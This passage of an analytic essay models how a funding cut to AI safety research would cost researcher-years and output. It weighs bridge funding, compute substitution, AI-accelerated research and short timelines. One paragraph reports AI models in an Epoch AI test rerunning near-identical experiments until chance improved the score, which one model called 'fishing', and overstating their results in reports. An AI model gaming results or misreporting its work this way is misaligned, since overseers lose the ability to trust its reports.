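| No-shock path | After the shock, funding returns to | Researchers in year 10 without the shock | Researcher-years lost | Share of ten-year total |
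|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Its old level | 1,000 | 2,487 | 25% |
| 10% growth a year | The growing path | 2,594 | 6,015 | 34% |
| 10% growth a year | Its old level | 2,594 | 10,018 | 57% |
| 20% growth a year | Its old level | 6,192 | 23,638 | 76% |

The reference shock ends with funding at its old level, so the second row is a milder case. Even in that case, the field is 22% short of researchers in year 10, because funding recovers faster than the field can train them.

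About 7,500 of the 10,018 researcher-years in the third row are growth that never happened, and they count as a loss only if the 2026 boom would have continued without the cut. A critic and a defender of the cut could therefore agree on what happened to actual researchers and still differ fourfold in their estimates of the loss. The flat figure is safer to quote, provided it isn't presented as an upper limit.

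### A permanent cut, a bridge and a crash

| Run | Fewest researchers | Back to full strength | Researcher-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference shock | 500 in years 3–5 | Year 9 | 2,487 |
| Permanent cut | 500 from year 3 | Never | 4,250 |
| Bridge: everyone stays one more year | 500 in years 4–5 | Year 9 | 1,987 |
| Bridge: 125 people stay for four years | 625 in years 3–5 | Year 8 | 1,750 |
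| In-house funding also falls | 700 of 1,300 in years 3–5 | Year 9 | 2,938 |

If the money never came back, the number of researchers would be the same as in the reference shock until year 6, output until year 7, and techniques from new lines of research until year 13. Anyone who wanted to know before year 6 whether the damage was permanent would have to ask donors about their plans.

One year of bridge funding could keep all staff in their posts for a year longer. It would pay for 250 otherwise unfunded posts in year 2 and 250 in year 3, at a cost of about $75 million in salaries at the rate assumed earlier. This would save only the 500 researcher-years it funds directly. The same money could instead keep 125 extra people from year 3 through year 6. That would save 737 researcher-years, because those people would keep training others and no posts would stand empty when funding returns.

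The second plan is better in theory but harder to carry out. Someone has to choose the 125 people and promise them the money before they become unsure of their funding and look for other jobs, as happened at some of the labs whose grants were late. If the cut turns out to be permanent, this plan, like the first, keeps only the people it funds.

The last run adds 300 safety researchers at AI companies, in line with Olson's rough count, and removes a third of them on the same timetable. The two groups together fall from 1,300 to 700 in this crash, compared with 800 in the reference shock, and the company dismissals add about 450 researcher-years to the loss. Headcount probably understates the harm, because companies did most of the work of turning past ideas into techniques. If the crash also delayed that work by two years, techniques from new lines of research would be scarcest in years 12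 to 14.

### If AI does the research

The weakest assumption in all the runs above is that a researcher in year 10 will be no more productive than one today. The evidence from 2026 on this is mixed.

AI models are improving quickly at research tasks with a clear measure of success. METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold, to more than a year of working time, in the two years that the projection allows for training one researcher.

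METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities at the company had been advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

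In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing for training, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

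AI agents have done worse at research without a clear measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors rejected both AI-written papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either.

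Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism by adding caveats. More money would not have helped them, so a donor could not yet have bought good research by paying for computing instead of people.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different test, run for Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one described this in its notes as fishing. The models' reports overstated the results, so people had to check everything.

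Alignment research involves a lot of this harder kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators and theorists spend their days on similar tasks.

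Sceptics doubt that the time horizon is a good guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than those AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day's work.

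These findings are compatible, because AI can make a good researcher much faster and still be unable to replace her. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the work AI doesn't speed up limits these gains. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, she can at most double her output.

If output per researcher doubles every two years, halving the number of researchers still halves output compared with what it would have been. But the number of papers never drops below its starting level. It is about twice that level in years 2, 3 and 4 and then climbs, so the cut would look like a pause in growth. Over ten years the field loses 19% of the output it would have had, instead of the 25% it would lose if output per researcher stayed constant, because more of the output comes in years 9 and 10, when most researchers are back. The absolute loss is eight times as large, equal to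 about 20 years of output at today's rate.

### When computing replaces salaries

AI would change the timing more if organisations spent their grants on computing instead of staff. A director can cut computing in a day, without waiting for notice periods or contracts to end, and can buy it again as soon as the money returns, without training new staff for two years.

The table compares research output in three versions of the reference shock. The first is the central run. The second uses Cotra's equal weighting, with output proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and computing. In the third, output depends on computing alone. Computing has no runway, so it changes as soon as new funding commitments do, but results still take a year to appear.

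| Year | Researchers only | Researchers and computing | Computing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 61 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 56 | 63 |
| 7 | 63 | 74 | 88 |
| 8 | 74 | 86 | 100 |
| 9 | 89 | 95 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With computing alone, output starts falling a year sooner and returns to normal two years sooner. The total loss is only slightly smaller, at 2.25 years of output instead of 2.49. If AI agents also published within weeks, the decline and the recovery would each come another year sooner.

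Unlike an organisation that spends only on staff, one that also spends on computing can respond to a moderate funding cut without laying anyone off. Suppose a lab that splits its spending equally between staff and computing loses a quarter of its income. If it cuts both by a quarter, output falls to 75%. If it keeps all its staff and halves its computing, output falls to 71%, but it avoids having to find and train people later. That is worth losing four more percentage points of output for a few years. A deeper cut rules this out, because a lab that lost half its income and kept everyone would have no money left for computing.

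Falling prices would further reduce the effect of the cut. If the cost of a given amount of AI research halved every year, a field with half its budget could do the same research one year later. But lower prices would also help companies make AI more capable, so a one-year delay could be more serious than it is now.

The middle column is probably the best guide to the next few years for interpretability, control and other experimental work, since agents already do much of the engineering. Theory is closer to the first column as long as people have to choose the problems. Both judgements could be out of date within a year or two, because the agents in the tests above were not the strongest models available by December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer ones.

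### If powerful AI comes first

Much of the projected damage comes late. The supply of techniques from new lines of research stays at its full level until year 8 and is lowest in years 10 to 12. Some people expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything long before then, in which case the late losses might never matter.

Cotra gives the starkest version of the short-timeline view, writing that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year. In the projection, the funding cut hasn't eliminated any research posts by then. On the short-timeline view, a funder should ignore what a cut does in year 10 and ask which teams could help in the next few months. That would favour people who test and monitor current models over theorists with a ten-year programme.

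*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long-horizon research is still valuable even if powerful AI is close. Even a very incomplete line of research can guide what a later AI works on. Without such starting points, people would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgement about which problems matter. The argument depends only on there being a period in which AI can do alignment research and people can still direct it.

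If that is right, the loss that matters is missing output rather than missing techniques, and it comes much sooner. In the central run, outside-funded researchers produce 3.75 years' worth of work in the first five years of the shock instead of five. An AI that took over the research at the start of year 6 would have a quarter less of their recent work to build on.

A commenter replying on the same page objects that short timelines still make long-term research far less useful, perhaps by a factor of ten, mainly because the same people could spend their time on the safety of existing systems. The commenter adds that half a paper on decision theory may not help a future AI very much. Owen and Bye's experiment gives this objection some support. Models that had memorised the human method, or received the finished paper, still did not match its results. Today's models would presumably get even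 less from an unfinished paper, though the argument is about later models.

Another reply is that years could pass between early general AI and a system far beyond human ability, and methods that work on the first might fail on the second. Losses in years 9 to 15 would then come when people needed new methods.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) offers a way to organise the disagreement, in which a funder should multiply the probability of each timeline by its leverage, meaning the good that extra effort would do in it. If powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 39% chance that it will not have arrived by the start of year 10. At 30% a year, that chance is only 4%. For the start of year 4, when output first reaches its lowest point, the chances are 73% and 34%.

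At 10% a year, a loss in year 4 deserves about twice the weight of an equal loss in year 10, and at 30% a year it deserves more than eight times the weight. The earlier loss could deserve more weight than this or less. Extra work may count for more if powerful AI comes soon, because few people will have worked on the problem by then, or for less if there is no time to turn the work into anything a developer can use.

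A funder who gives the short timeline a 10% chance should still care a good deal about theory and training. At 30%, the case for funding them rests mostly on unfinished work that an AI could continue. That is a reason to ask researchers who are about to lose their posts to publish their notes, failed attempts and open questions before they leave. Publishing these takes little effort and helps on either timeline.
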